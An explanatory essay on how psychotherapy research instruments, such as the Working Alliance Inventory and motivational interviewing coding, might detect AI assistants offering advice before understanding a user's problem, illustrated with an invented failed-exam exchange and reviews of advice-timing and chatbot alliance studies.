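# Measuring premature problem-solving and alliance quality in assistant conversations

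## What is premature problem-solving, and what is a working alliance?

Many people now bring personal troubles to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An assistant can offer solutions before it clearly understands the problem. Counsellors have long worried about the same habit in themselves, and psychotherapy researchers have built questionnaires and coding manuals for judging how well a helper and a client work together. Whether those instruments can detect this habit in an assistant depends on exactly what the habit is, and a short invented exchange helps to define it.

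A user writes, "I failed my licensing exam again. I can't face telling my parents." Suppose the assistant could send one of two replies. Reply A offers sympathy ("I'm so sorry, that must be really hard") and then five tips: ask for a breakdown of the score, draw up a study timetable, find a tutor, sit timed practice papers, and pick a calm moment to tell the family. Reply B contains no tips and reads, "It sounds as if telling them feels worse than the result itself. What do you expect them to say?" The first sentence of Reply B is a reflection, a statement that repeats what the person said or adds meaning to it.

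The user said the difficulty was telling their parents, but four of the five tips in reply A are about something else. None of the tips is foolish, and someone who has failed an exam twice may well need a timetable.

Messages of this kind are common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 people in February 2026, found that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support. Only about half of US adults use chatbots at all, so this is roughly a fifth of users. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks down the same survey by age and shows the share falling from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 or over. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), based on a survey of 2,000 adults in December 2025, gives a higher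 British figure of 31%, but this is a percentage of regular users and includes "asking for help with decisions", a looser category than emotional support.

These conversations are a small share of what assistants handle. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Their own survey covered 349 Belgians who already used chatbots for mental health support, so it cannot show how common the practice is. Among the respondents, 87% of those from the general public and 96% of the students used ChatGPT, a general-purpose product. Few used anything built for companionship or therapy.

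### Timing, permission and fit

Premature problem-solving means offering solutions before the helper understands the situation and before the person has asked for or agreed to them. It has three parts, which can occur separately.

Timing is whether advice comes before or after questions. In reply A, the assistant gives advice with only two facts and no information on whether the parents know about the earlier failure, whether they paid for the course, or whether a job depends on the licence. Permission is whether the person asked for advice. The user's message contains no question or request. Fit is whether the advice takes account of what the person said. Reply A does badly here but doesn't fail completely, because the fifth tip is about the parents. However, "pick a calm moment" doesn't address the words "can't face".

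A reply can fail on any one of these and pass on the other two, as some variations on the exam case show.

| What happens | Timing | Permission | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks how to break the news. The assistant drafts a message to the parents at once, with no idea whether they know about the first failure. | fails | passes | passes |
| After several questions the assistant has learned that the user's sister once failed the same exam. Nobody has asked for advice, but it suggests telling the sister first. | passes | fails | passes |
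| After several questions the user, who has mentioned working with a tutor since the spring, asks for study advice. The assistant recommends finding a tutor. | passes | passes | fails |

Fit here means fit with what the user has said, so the drafted message in the first row passes. It may still turn out to be the wrong message, in which case the reason will be bad timing.

The distinctions matter for measurement because a rater needs different evidence for each part. Timing is visible in the sequence of turns, so a rater could check it almost mechanically. For permission, the rater has to find where the user asks for a suggestion or agrees to an offer of one. Fit takes the most work because the rater has to compare each suggestion with everything that came before it. A developer who made an assistant ask one question before every suggestion would fix timing, the first row of the table, but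 not permission or fit.

Permission is probably the hardest of the three to judge, because people come to assistants wanting more than one thing. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* covers former users of a wellbeing app, 157 of whom named general-purpose AI as a source of mental health support. Of these, 77% used it for advice or problem-solving and 55% for venting or feeling heard. Respondents could choose several answers, and the totals imply that at least 50 of the 157 chose both. They had already sought out a wellbeing app, so they may not resemble users in general. Even someone who often wants advice may not want it in reply to a particular message.

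### The righting reflex

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change and discourages unrequested advice. It grew out of work with problem drinkers in the 1980s. In MI, the "righting reflex" is the helper's urge to fix things. Stephen Rollnick, who wrote the main textbook on MI with William Miller, explains the term in his talk *The Righting Reflex* with the example of a mother watching her child do a puzzle. The mother sees a wrong move and automatically corrects it, so the child loses the chance to learn how to solve the puzzle. Psychwire, the training company that hosts the talk, gives a clinical example in which a client mentions drinking more in the evenings after work and the therapist moves straight to a solution.

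In *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, Miller and Rollnick (2023) tell helpers to "be modest with your own desire to fix things and provide solutions," but they do not forbid advice. They describe a directing style, in which the helper tells people what to do, and a following style, in which the helper only listens. They place MI between the two and call it guiding. A hired guide in a foreign country uses their expertise, but the traveller decides where to go. Reply B would therefore be a poor place to stop. If the user answers that their father will shout and asks how to handle it, an assistant using the guiding style can offer advice.

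In the same chapter, Miller and Rollnick think that sympathy does not protect against fixing, because feeling sorry for someone may nudge a helper into acting like a technician who finds the fault and corrects it. Reply A, with its kind first line followed by five tips, fits this pattern. They also think that supplying what a person lacks is a reasonable approach to car repair or an infection, but usually a poor one when the conversation is about changing how someone lives. The exam case involves both kinds of problem, since study technique is fairly close to car repair but facing one's parents is not.

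The idea carries over to assistants only in part. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide, quotes Miller and Rollnick's definition of MI as a style for "the common problem of ambivalence about change". The user may be torn about telling the parents but shows no sign of ambivalence about passing the exam, and many problems people bring to assistants involve none. The word "reflex" also needs care, because a counsellor feels a pull towards fixing and can learn to notice it, while a transcript shows only that an assistant's suggestions come early.

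### Bordin's working alliance

A working alliance involves both sides of the conversation, unlike the righting reflex, which concerns only one. The idea has roots in psychoanalysis, but its usual modern form comes from the psychologist Edward Bordin. *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (Bordin, 1979) describes three features: agreement on goals, an assignment of tasks, and the development of bonds.

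Goals are what the two people are trying to change. Tasks are what each of them will do about it. Tasks differ a great deal between schools of therapy; a psychoanalyst asks the patient to say whatever comes to mind, while a behaviour therapist may ask for a daily tally of assertive acts. Bordin thought that how well a task works depends on how well the therapist can link it to the patient's own sense of the difficulty and wish to change. Bonds are the trust and attachment that the work requires. They also vary in kind, so filling in a form for a therapist builds a different bond from hearing the therapist's own feelings.

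On this account, reply A goes wrong by assuming a goal (passing next time) and assigning tasks that serve it. The user has not agreed to make that goal the subject of the conversation, and nobody has explained how a study timetable relates to the dread of a phone call home. The sympathetic first line might help the bond a little, but the bond may matter less than agreement on goals and tasks. *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures*, a study of 221 client records from a training clinic, found that disagreement over goals or tasks was more likely than a weakening bond to lead to a rupture (a breakdown in the alliance).

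Advice is compatible with a working alliance. Behaviour therapy is full of instructions, and Bordin thought it had a working alliance like any other therapy, only with narrower goals and different demands. If the user had written "help me pass next time", reply A's first four tips would be reasonable candidates for agreed tasks.

The alliance is a property of the patient and therapist as a pair. For Bordin, its strength depends on how well both people fit the demands of their work together, so a therapist using the same method may have a strong alliance with one patient and a weak one with another. In Horvath and Marx's account of Bordin's theory, both people must see the tasks as relevant and effective and endorse the goals. Later definitions also emphasize what the two do together. Castonguay, Constantino and Grosse Holtforth (2006) report a growing consensus that the alliance consists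 of "interactive, collaborative elements of the relationship" within an affectionate bond, and Fluckiger et al. (2018) likewise define it by the collaborative side of the relationship.

So neither reply A nor reply B has an alliance score, because agreement exists only once the user has responded. If the user answers A with "Yes, a timetable, can you help me make one?", there is now a shared goal and a shared task, and A has turned out well. If the user answers B with "I don't want to talk about them, I want to know how to pass," B has not led to agreement, though the next turn can repair that. A single reply can still make agreement more or less likely, and B seems the better choice because it invites the user to say what they want from the conversation.

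Bordin's theory is hard to apply to assistants for two reasons. First, it requires both parties to endorse the goals, and it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to endorse anything. Second, people may spend too little time with an assistant to form much of a bond. Bordin observed that people care more about liking each other when they expect to meet several times a week for years than when they expect to part within three months. In the student sample of Bernaerts and colleagues, about four in five said that their mental health conversations with chatbots usually lasted 15 minutes or less, and most had them rarely. Agreement on a goal and a task can form in 15 minutes, but it is harder to say what kind of bond can. Bordin did intend the idea to extend beyond therapy, however, and named teacher and student, community group and leader, and parent and child as pairs to which it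 might apply.

### Three kinds of measure

Researchers who want to know how a helping conversation went have three places to look.

Researchers can measure the alliance by asking the client. The Working Alliance Inventory turns Bordin's goals, tasks and bond into statements that a client rates. Its 12-item short form, the WAI-SR, is the most relevant version here. After reply A, the exam user might rate how far they and the assistant agreed on what to work on. The main advantage of asking is that only the user knows whether they felt understood, but politeness, relief and a general liking for the product can all raise the rating.

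They can have trained observers read or listen to the conversation. Some observers rate the alliance as a whole. Others classify each of the helper's utterances with a manual such as the MITI, which is used to grade how closely a session follows MI. An observer could mark B as one reflection and one question, and A as a run of advice without permission, without asking the user anything. Raue, Castonguay and Goldfried (1993) point out that observers can also work on archived sessions, which is convenient for assistant conversations because they are already text. But observers cannot tell when a user closes the window feeling dismissed, or finds the third tip useful without saying so.

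Or they can look at a later outcome, such as whether the user told the parents, how the user is sleeping a month later, or whether the user retook the exam. These outcomes are what people ultimately care about, but they are an imprecise way to judge one reply because so much else happens in a month.

The three kinds of measure are related. Raue and colleagues cite research in which a good alliance early in therapy, as rated by observers, predicted a successful outcome. This is a correlation, though, and some clients may be both easier to work with and quicker to recover. Bordin cites findings from client-centred therapy that are consistent with this. The clients who were best able at the outset to do what the therapy asked were judged to have improved most.

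### Reliability and construct validity

Any of these measures can fail in two ways. It can be inconsistent, or it can be consistent about the wrong thing.

Reliability is consistency, which for coded conversations is usually tested by checking whether independent raters agree. Raw agreement overstates reliability because raters sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two raters label the same 100 replies as premature or not, each calls 90 of them premature, and they agree on 86. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The standard correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was achievable beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

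One common test of a questionnaire is whether answers to its items rise and fall together. Bernaerts and colleagues gave students and members of the general public a six-item questionnaire on the "digital working alliance" with a chatbot. They report a Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, of 0.73 for students and 0.83 for the general public. These values are acceptable to good, meaning that people answered the six items in a coherent way.

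These results do not mean that people had a working alliance with ChatGPT. That is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. People who merely like the product might agree with all six statements and produce an equally high alpha.

Alliance questionnaires have had this difficulty among humans, too. *Views of the therapeutic alliance* analysed ratings by 176 clients and 133 sets of ratings by therapists on three established questionnaires, including a short form of the Working Alliance Inventory. It used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers go together. In general, the groups matched poorly with the components that each questionnaire's designers had intended. Clients seemed to see the alliance in six parts, including collaborative work, bond and confidence in progress. Five of those six still predicted how clients or therapists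 rated the outcome after therapy, so a score can be useful for prediction even if it is mislabelled.

A measure can be easy to count without showing whether advice is premature. Advice density, for example, is the number of actionable suggestions in a conversation divided by its length. Two raters could easily agree that reply A contains five suggestions and reply B contains none. But reply A would have the same count if the user had asked for five tips, and in that case the advice would not be premature.

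## Does early advice do harm when people help people?

Calling advice premature implies that it would have been better given later or not at all. Psychologists were testing that idea on human helpers long before people could ask chatbots for advice. They have coded recordings of therapy, assigned clients at random to gentler or blunter counsellors, and asked students to judge advice from an imagined friend. There is fairly good evidence that pushy or badly timed advice changes how people react in the conversation, but much less evidence on whether they end up worse off.

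### Teaching, confronting and resistance

Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, coded what therapists did and how clients reacted in videotaped therapy sessions. Clients were more likely to be noncompliant after the therapist did something coded as "teach" or "confront", and less likely after "facilitate" or "support".

Lecturing may provoke resistance, but resistant clients may also drive therapists to lecture. Patterson and Forgatch tested whether the therapist's behaviour causes resistance by using an ABAB design, in which the therapist works one way for a stretch (A), changes a behaviour (B), goes back to the first way, and then repeats the change. This design compares each client with themselves, and a coincidence would have to happen twice to look like an effect. The experiment varied teaching and confronting, and these produced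 more noncompliance, so the therapist's behaviour causes at least some of the resistance.

The paper's subtitle, "A Paradox for the Behavior Modifier", refers to the difficulty that a behaviour therapist can hardly avoid teaching. Useful instruction may inevitably provoke some resistance, and a client who objects during the session may still use the lesson at home.

On the whole, though, resistance seems to be a bad sign. *Observation of client resistance* covers 27 families who sought help managing a child's behaviour, 18 of whom finished treatment. Resistance scores varied with the likelihood of finishing and with the therapists' ratings of the outcome. The sample is small, and a family that already thinks the treatment is failing has reason both to resist and to leave.

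Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session "motivational checkup" and followed them for a year. They randomly assigned the drinkers to a directive, confrontational counsellor, a client-centred counsellor or a waiting list. Overall, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down at one year. The confrontational style produced more resistance, which predicted a worse outcome. The more the therapist confronted, the more the client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65).

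Squared, that large correlation means that differences in confronting went along with about 42% of the variation in drinking. But counsellors may have confronted the heaviest drinkers most because there was more to confront. Random assignment protects only the comparison between the two styles from this kind of bias, and the styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. With an average of 14 people per group, the trial could also have missed a moderate difference between them, so the causal question remains open. In any case, confronting is harsher than anything in reply A, which gives five tips to the user who failed an exam and does not argue with them.

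An earlier finding suggests that instruction and empathy can go together. According to *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, Miller trained nine counsellors both in a behavioural programme for controlling drinking and in listening with empathy. Three supervisors watched them deliver the programme and ranked them by the empathy they showed. The ranking predicted about two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later (r = 0.82). With only nine counsellors, the exact figure is unreliable. Still, all nine taught a set of techniques, so the differences in their results can't be explained by some of them refraining from teaching.

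### Where the expected links fail

According to the theory behind motivational interviewing (MI), what the counsellor says affects what the client says, which in turn predicts what the client later does. Client statements in favour of changing are "change talk" and statements against it are "sustain talk". Unrequested advice is an "MI-inconsistent" behaviour, as are confrontations and warnings, and the theory predicts that these behaviours will reduce change talk and increase sustain talk.

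Two meta-analyses tested the links by pooling studies in which observers had coded real sessions, mostly about alcohol or drugs. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) covered 12 studies with 1,004 people. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) covered 36 studies with 3,025 people. For 34 of these studies, Magill, Apodaca and colleagues got the correlations directly from the original researchers, which reduces the risk that unwelcome results were left out.

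| Link | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent behaviour and more change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| MI-consistent behaviour and more sustain talk | not significant | 0.40 |
| MI-inconsistent behaviour and less change talk | 0.17 | not significant |
| MI-inconsistent behaviour and more sustain talk | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Change talk and better outcome | not significant | not significant |
| Sustain talk and worse outcome | 0.24 | 0.19 |
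| Counsellor's empathy and better outcome | not tested | not significant |

The case against unrequested advice depends on the fourth and sixth rows. Counsellors who confronted, warned or advised without being asked heard more sustain talk, and clients who produced more sustain talk did worse later. Both correlations are small. If the whole effect ran through sustain talk, its size would be roughly the product of the two, 0.16 × 0.19, or about 0.03, which is close to zero. The correlation between these counsellor behaviours and sustain talk also varied widely between studies in the 2018 analysis, from −0.18 to 0.52.

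Magill and colleagues nonetheless call MI-inconsistent behaviours "harmful in the context of MI". That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a chain of two weak correlations, especially since the analysis did not test whether these behaviours predicted outcomes directly. But the data don't show that unrequested advice is harmless either. The counsellors were trained and monitored as part of clinical trials and rarely used MI-inconsistent behaviours, which limits how strong any correlation could be. The studies also counted unrequested advice together with confrontations and warnings, so even a strong correlation would not have shown the effect of advice alone.

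In the larger analysis, the approved (MI-consistent) behaviours were associated with more change talk but also with more sustain talk, partly because longer sessions contain more of everything. Proportions adjust for session length, and they support the theory somewhat better. Counsellors with a higher share of MI-consistent behaviour had clients with a higher share of change talk (r = 0.11), and those clients later showed less of the risky behaviour (r = 0.16). The ratio of reflections to questions had no significant link to the share of change talk.

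*Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* (2016), a review of 37 studies, is more favourable and concludes that clients' language was consistently related to good outcomes. By Magill and colleagues' count, the review found support for two of its seven proposed pathways and mixed results for the other five.

These are all correlations between events in the same conversations. A client who is determined to keep drinking may produce sustain talk, draw warnings from the counsellor and go on drinking, even if the warnings did no harm.

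### Feng's experiments on the order of steps

Bo Feng, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, has directly tested the order of support and advice. In her "integrated model of advice-giving", the helper first gives emotional support, which eases the distress and makes the conversation feel safe. The helper then asks about the problem to learn whether advice is relevant and which solutions the person has already tried or planned. Advice comes last, if at all. By this account, reply A gives support and advice but skips the questions in between.

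Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, tested the model on 572 students in the United States and 540 in China. Each read a transcript of someone talking to a friend about a problem and imagined being the person with the problem. The problem was a failed exam in half the versions and an underpaid part-time job in the other half. Feng wrote the friend's part in eleven ways: all six orders of the three steps, the four ways of pairing advice with one other step, and advice alone. The students then rated the quality of the advice and their intention to follow it on scales from 1 to 7.

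| | Quality of advice | Intention to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support before the advice | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| Emotional support after the advice | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| No emotional support | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| Inquiry before the advice | 5.76 | 5.28 |
| Inquiry after the advice | 5.15 | 4.96 |
| No inquiry | 5.21 | 4.82 |

Students randomly assigned to different scripts rated the same advice differently, so the order of the steps caused the difference. Advice followed by questions was rated no higher in quality than advice with no questions at all, whereas comfort helped somewhat even when it came after the advice. The effects were small, with the placement of questions or comfort each explaining 4 or 5% of the variation in quality ratings and 2 or 3% of the variation in intentions.

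Feng also compared the full sequence, which puts comfort first, with a version that put inquiry before comfort. The full sequence scored higher on both quality (5.68 against 5.14) and intention (6.11 against 5.64). The quality figures are odd because 5.68 is slightly below the 5.74 average for all scripts that put comfort before advice, so at least one other script in that group must have scored higher. The quality and intention figures may be swapped in the paper, which would fit the group averages better. Either way, the evidence for putting advice after the other steps is stronger than the evidence for a particular order of comfort and questions.

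The results were similar in both countries. Feng reports one cultural difference. Americans rated advice higher than Chinese students did when it came with emotional support (5.81 against 5.41) or with inquiry (5.77 against 5.37). This may only reflect a habit of giving higher ratings, because Americans also rated the advice higher in general (5.72 against 5.25), and the effect of emotional support on quality ratings did not differ significantly between the two countries.

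Other tests of the model have had mixed results. In Feng's dissertation, *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, 431 American and 220 Chinese students also judged advice more effective when it followed the full sequence. But an experiment with European Americans that Feng published in 2009 found no advantage for advice given after inquiry over advice given without inquiry.

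The 2014 experiment probably makes inquiry look less useful than it is. Feng kept the advice the same in every script, which isolates the effect of order but removes the main reason for asking questions first, which is that the answers should change the advice. In the exam case, learning that the parents don't know about the first failure would lead to different suggestions. Feng's students could give the friend credit for seeming interested, but the friend's questions never led to advice that fit the situation better.

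Other features of the design make it hard to know how far the findings extend. The students were imagining a conversation, and nobody checked what anyone did next. The person in the transcript always said that they did not know what to do, which Feng counts as asking for advice. The user in the exam case did not say this. Feng expects the preparatory steps to matter more when nobody has asked for advice. That is plausible, but this experiment could not test it.

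### The case for getting to solutions

Solving problems sometimes helps. Problem-solving therapy, which dates from the 1970s, treats depression and other difficulties by working on a person's practical problems. *The efficacy of problem solving therapy* (Malouff, Thorsteinsson and Schutte, 2007) pooled 31 studies with 2,895 participants. It measured effects as d, the difference between group averages in standard deviations, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The therapy outperformed no treatment by 1.37. It outperformed both usual treatment and an attention placebo, in which people get a helper's time without the active method, by 0.54. Its advantage over other genuine therapies was 0.22, which was not statistically significant.

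The size of the effect depended on whether a developer of the therapy had helped to run the study, which is a reason for caution. But a later meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Problem-solving therapy for depression* (2009), reached a similar conclusion. It found that the therapy was as effective as other psychological therapies and medication, and more effective than support or attention alone.

The evidence for young people is weaker. *Problem-solving training as an active ingredient of treatment for youth depression* found only four trials, with 524 participants aged 14 to 24, and their combined effect was small and not statistically significant. In the one trial with a low risk of bias, the training helped young people solve their problems but did not reduce their emotional symptoms more than the control condition did.

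These trials are strong evidence that working on problems can help, but they don't support reply A. *Problem-solving therapy for adult depression* (Cuijpers et al., 2018) describes the therapy as training people in "adaptive problem-solving attitudes and skills". In the usual version, the client defines the problem, lists possible solutions, picks one and tries it out, while the therapist teaches the method. Five ready-made tips leave out the client's part. An assistant would be much closer to what the trials tested if it asked the exam user which problem to tackle first and then helped them think of solutions.

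A small piece of evidence on single sessions more directly challenges the idea that understanding must come first. *Effectiveness of single-session therapy for adult common mental disorders*, a systematic review, includes a 1993 trial that randomly assigned female college students with symptoms of depression to one session of therapy focused on either solutions or the problem. Depression scores fell by about one standard deviation in both groups over the next 7 to 10 days, with no significant difference between them. There was no untreated group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, and failing to find a difference does not show that the two approaches are equal. But the trial found no sign that starting from solutions did harm, and one short meeting is closer to a typical conversation with an assistant than a course of therapy is.

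Friends also seem to value help with the problem itself. In *Advisor Interaction Goals and Verbal Messages*, recipients rated advisers as more helpful when the advisers were more intent on solving the problem, but not when they were more intent on giving emotional support. This is a correlation, and advisers may become keener to solve a problem because they see a good solution. Still, the finding fits the survey of former users of a wellbeing app, in which advice was a more common use of general-purpose AI than venting.

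Only reflecting someone's feelings also carries a risk, because it may keep them going over the same worry. The exam user, for example, could spend every evening describing the dread of that phone call without getting any closer to making it. The trials support this concern only indirectly. Problem-solving therapy reduced depression more than support and attention did, but this does not show that listening made anyone worse or prolonged their rumination.

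### Order, permission and content

The best evidence on order is Feng's, which is experimental and favours asking before advising, but it measures how good advice seems to people imagining a conversation. Patterson and Forgatch's experiment shows that teaching and confronting can provoke resistance in real therapy, but not that the same teaching would have been better received later. None of the experiments changed only the timing of advice in real conversations and then followed what happened in people's lives.

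Asking permission before giving advice has less experimental support than its place in counselling manuals might suggest. In *Relationship closeness predicts unsolicited advice giving in supportive interactions*, Feng and Magen (2016) review research on unrequested advice and conclude that it is usually less welcome than advice people have asked for. Recipients tend to find it inappropriate or unhelpful, and it may add to their stress. In marriages, too much support of this kind is a bigger risk factor for dissatisfaction than too little. But people don't receive unrequested advice at random, and those who are visibly struggling or have an already critical spouse may get more of it. Feng and Magen also cite studies in which unrequested support helped, particularly when it was subtle, and others in which Russians saw advice as a more normal part of friendship than European Americans did.

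Feng and Magen's own experiments show how common it is to give advice nobody asked for. They gave 117 students and 70 other adults short complaints from a friend, none of which asked for advice, and had them write a reply. About 70% of the first replies contained advice. To a friend who called their job boring but needed the money, one person replied, "You should quit." Close friends got more advice than less close ones (76% against 65% among the students). Feng and Magen acknowledge that the rate in conversation is probably lower, because people replying to a written scenario can't get answers and so have little reason to ask questions. Still, an assistant that gives advice in its first reply is doing what most of these people did.

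Content may matter at least as much as either. Feng's advice was good, and it scored above 5 out of 7 even in the wrong place. In another experiment in Feng's dissertation, with 248 American and 227 Chinese students, advice did better when the friend explained why it would work, showed that it was feasible, dealt with its drawbacks and put it politely. "Pick a calm moment to tell the family" may be polite, but it does none of the other things. The assistant would have to ask about this particular family before it could explain why the advice would work for them.

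## What can an alliance questionnaire say about an assistant?

Psychologists have long asked clients to rate how well they and their therapist work together, and in recent years researchers have asked users of therapy chatbots the same questions. The chatbots score surprisingly well, often close to human therapists. The meaning of these scores is much less clear, and they are a poor way to detect premature advice, because a user who likes tips may rate a hasty reply highly.

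### The Working Alliance Inventory

Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published the Working Alliance Inventory in 1989. The original has 36 statements, 12 each about goals, tasks and the bond. There are separate versions for clients, therapists and observers, and a researcher could also prompt a language model to fill in the observer version. The short revised version, the WAI-SR, keeps four statements for each part. The client rates every statement from 1 to 5, and the score is the average. There is no agreed pass mark, though chatbot researchers often call a bond score of 3.45 or more "high", a threshold taken from a trial of treatments for chronic tinnitus.

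With human therapists, the inventory has a good record by the usual standards. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) reports typical Cronbach's alphas of 0.81 to 0.87 for it and the three other main questionnaires, so people answer the statements consistently. It is also the most popular of the four, and 73 of the 105 newer articles in the review used a questionnaire based on its items. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) cites validation research in which answers to the WAI-SR fell into the three intended groups. That is a better result than in *Views of the therapeutic alliance*, where clients' answers mostly did not group as the designers had planned.

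There is less reason to think that the WAI-SR measures the alliance itself rather than something close to it. In the research that Mostovoy and colleagues cite, it correlated at 0.64 or more with another alliance questionnaire, but also at 0.67 with a questionnaire that asks parents how satisfied they are with a treatment. These figures come from different groups of people, so the small difference between them isn't meaningful. Still, the WAI-SR seems to correlate with satisfaction about as strongly as it does with another measure of the alliance.

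### Scoring the two replies

*Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) includes all 12 statements as worded for users of Wysa, a therapy chatbot, along with the average rating for each. The table below paraphrases the statements and adds invented ratings for the exam example from two imaginary users, one who likes tips and one who dreads the call to their parents. Both fill in the questionnaire after a single reply, sooner than its designers intended.

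| Statement | Part | Wysa users' average | Reply A, user likes tips | Reply A, user dreads the call | Reply B, user dreads the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am clearer about how I might change | task | 2.92 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| I have new ways of looking at my problem | task | 3.23 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| What we do will help me make the changes I want | task | 3.62 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| We are working on my problem in the right way | task | 3.56 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
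| We set goals together | goal | 3.38 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| We are working towards goals we both accept | goal | 3.77 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| We agree on what matters for me to work on | goal | 3.83 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| We understand which changes would be good for me | goal | 3.51 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| It likes me | bond | 3.72 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| We respect each other | bond | 4.40 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| It appreciates me | bond | 3.95 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
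| It cares about me even when it disapproves of what I do | bond | 3.86 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | | 3.64 | 3.75 | 2.08 | 3.08 |

None of the 12 statements mentions advice or questions, let alone which came first, so bad timing can lower the score only if it makes the user unhappy about something the statements do cover. The statements about shared goals reflect permission indirectly, and the statement about working on the problem in the right way reflects fit. The questionnaire can detect premature advice when the user notices and minds it, as the second user does. The first user wanted tips and got them, so reply A averages 3.75 for tasks and 4.00 for goals.

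The first user's judgment is reasonable, since five sensible tips are some help to a person who wants tips. But users can only compare a reply with what they already know, so they can't see the better suggestion that a few questions might have led to, such as first telling the sister who once failed the same exam, and then the parents.

The second user rates reply B a full point above reply A, but that score is still below the 3.75 that the first user gives reply A. After one question, nobody has set a goal, and half of the task statements are about whether the user is clearer about how to change or is getting closer to it. A questionnaire given this early will tend to favour an assistant that has already produced something.

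Researchers could add a statement such as "It understood my situation before it gave me advice". This would be directly relevant to premature problem-solving, but researchers would need to validate it separately, and users would still be judging how well an assistant understood them without knowing what it had failed to ask.

A transcript in Flückiger and colleagues illustrates how much an alliance rating can depend on when it is taken. In the fifth session of therapy for anxiety, a client calls the therapist the expert and asks, "aren't you going to tell me what I should do?" The therapist turns instead to the diary of thoughts the client had agreed to keep. The client calls it silly, then admits to being afraid of looking honestly at an old, wilder self and unsure whether to discuss the diary with their wife. A rating taken just after the client's question might well have been low, and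 it might have been much higher ten minutes later.

### What a correlation of 0.28 means

Researchers value alliance scores mainly because the scores predict treatment outcomes. Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). Only 2% of the studies found a correlation in the opposite direction. Earlier meta-analyses, going back to 1991, found correlations between 0.21 and 0.29, so the estimate is unusually stable for psychology.

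The square of 0.278 is about 0.08, so alliance scores account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. *Psychotherapy Works* gives the same percentage and notes that most of the studies measured the alliance only once. If alliance and outcome scores both follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients in the upper half of alliance scores will do better than the typical patient, compared with 41% of those in the lower half. That difference is worthwhile across a whole clinic but is a weak basis for predicting how one person will do.

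Some of the correlation may run backwards, since patients who already feel better may rate their therapist more highly. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* describes a meta-analysis of individual patients' data which found that alliance and improvement influenced each other over the first seven sessions. The paper also cites evidence that differences in average alliance between therapists matter more for outcomes than differences among one therapist's patients. Because the same model talks to every user, comparing two assistants by their average scores is more like comparing two therapists than two patients.

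Even so, the correlation of 0.28 may not hold for assistants. The meta-analysis covered adults in treatment and related their alliance to an outcome measured at the end. Someone who spends ten minutes telling an assistant about a failed exam isn't in treatment and has no agreed outcome to measure. The correlation was almost the same for internet-based therapy (0.275, from 23 studies), but many internet therapies have a human therapist who writes to the patient, so this isn't evidence about software working alone.

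### Scores given to chatbots

All the scores in the next table come from the WAI-SR, with the chatbot in place of the therapist. The figures for Clare, a chatbot that people can phone or text, come from *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025) and their follow-up, *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health* (2026). The figure for Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, comes from the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025). Pat is the parenting chatbot that Mostovoy and colleagues studied.

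| Rated | Raters | Total | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wysa | 1,205 users, within 5 days of installing it | 3.64 | 3.98 |
| Woebot | 36,070 users | 3.36 | 3.8 |
| Clare, early | 348 users, 3–5 days after starting | 3.76 | 3.82 |
| Clare, later | the 53 who remained in the study at 4 weeks | 3.40 | 3.60 |
| Therabot | users in a trial of 210 adults | about 3.6 | not given |
| Pat | 54 parents, at week 4 | 4.10 | 4.03 |
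| Human therapists | 88 outpatients | about 3.8 | 4.00 |

The details of the studies greatly weaken their apparent finding that a chatbot can, within a week, form a working alliance about as good as a human therapist's.

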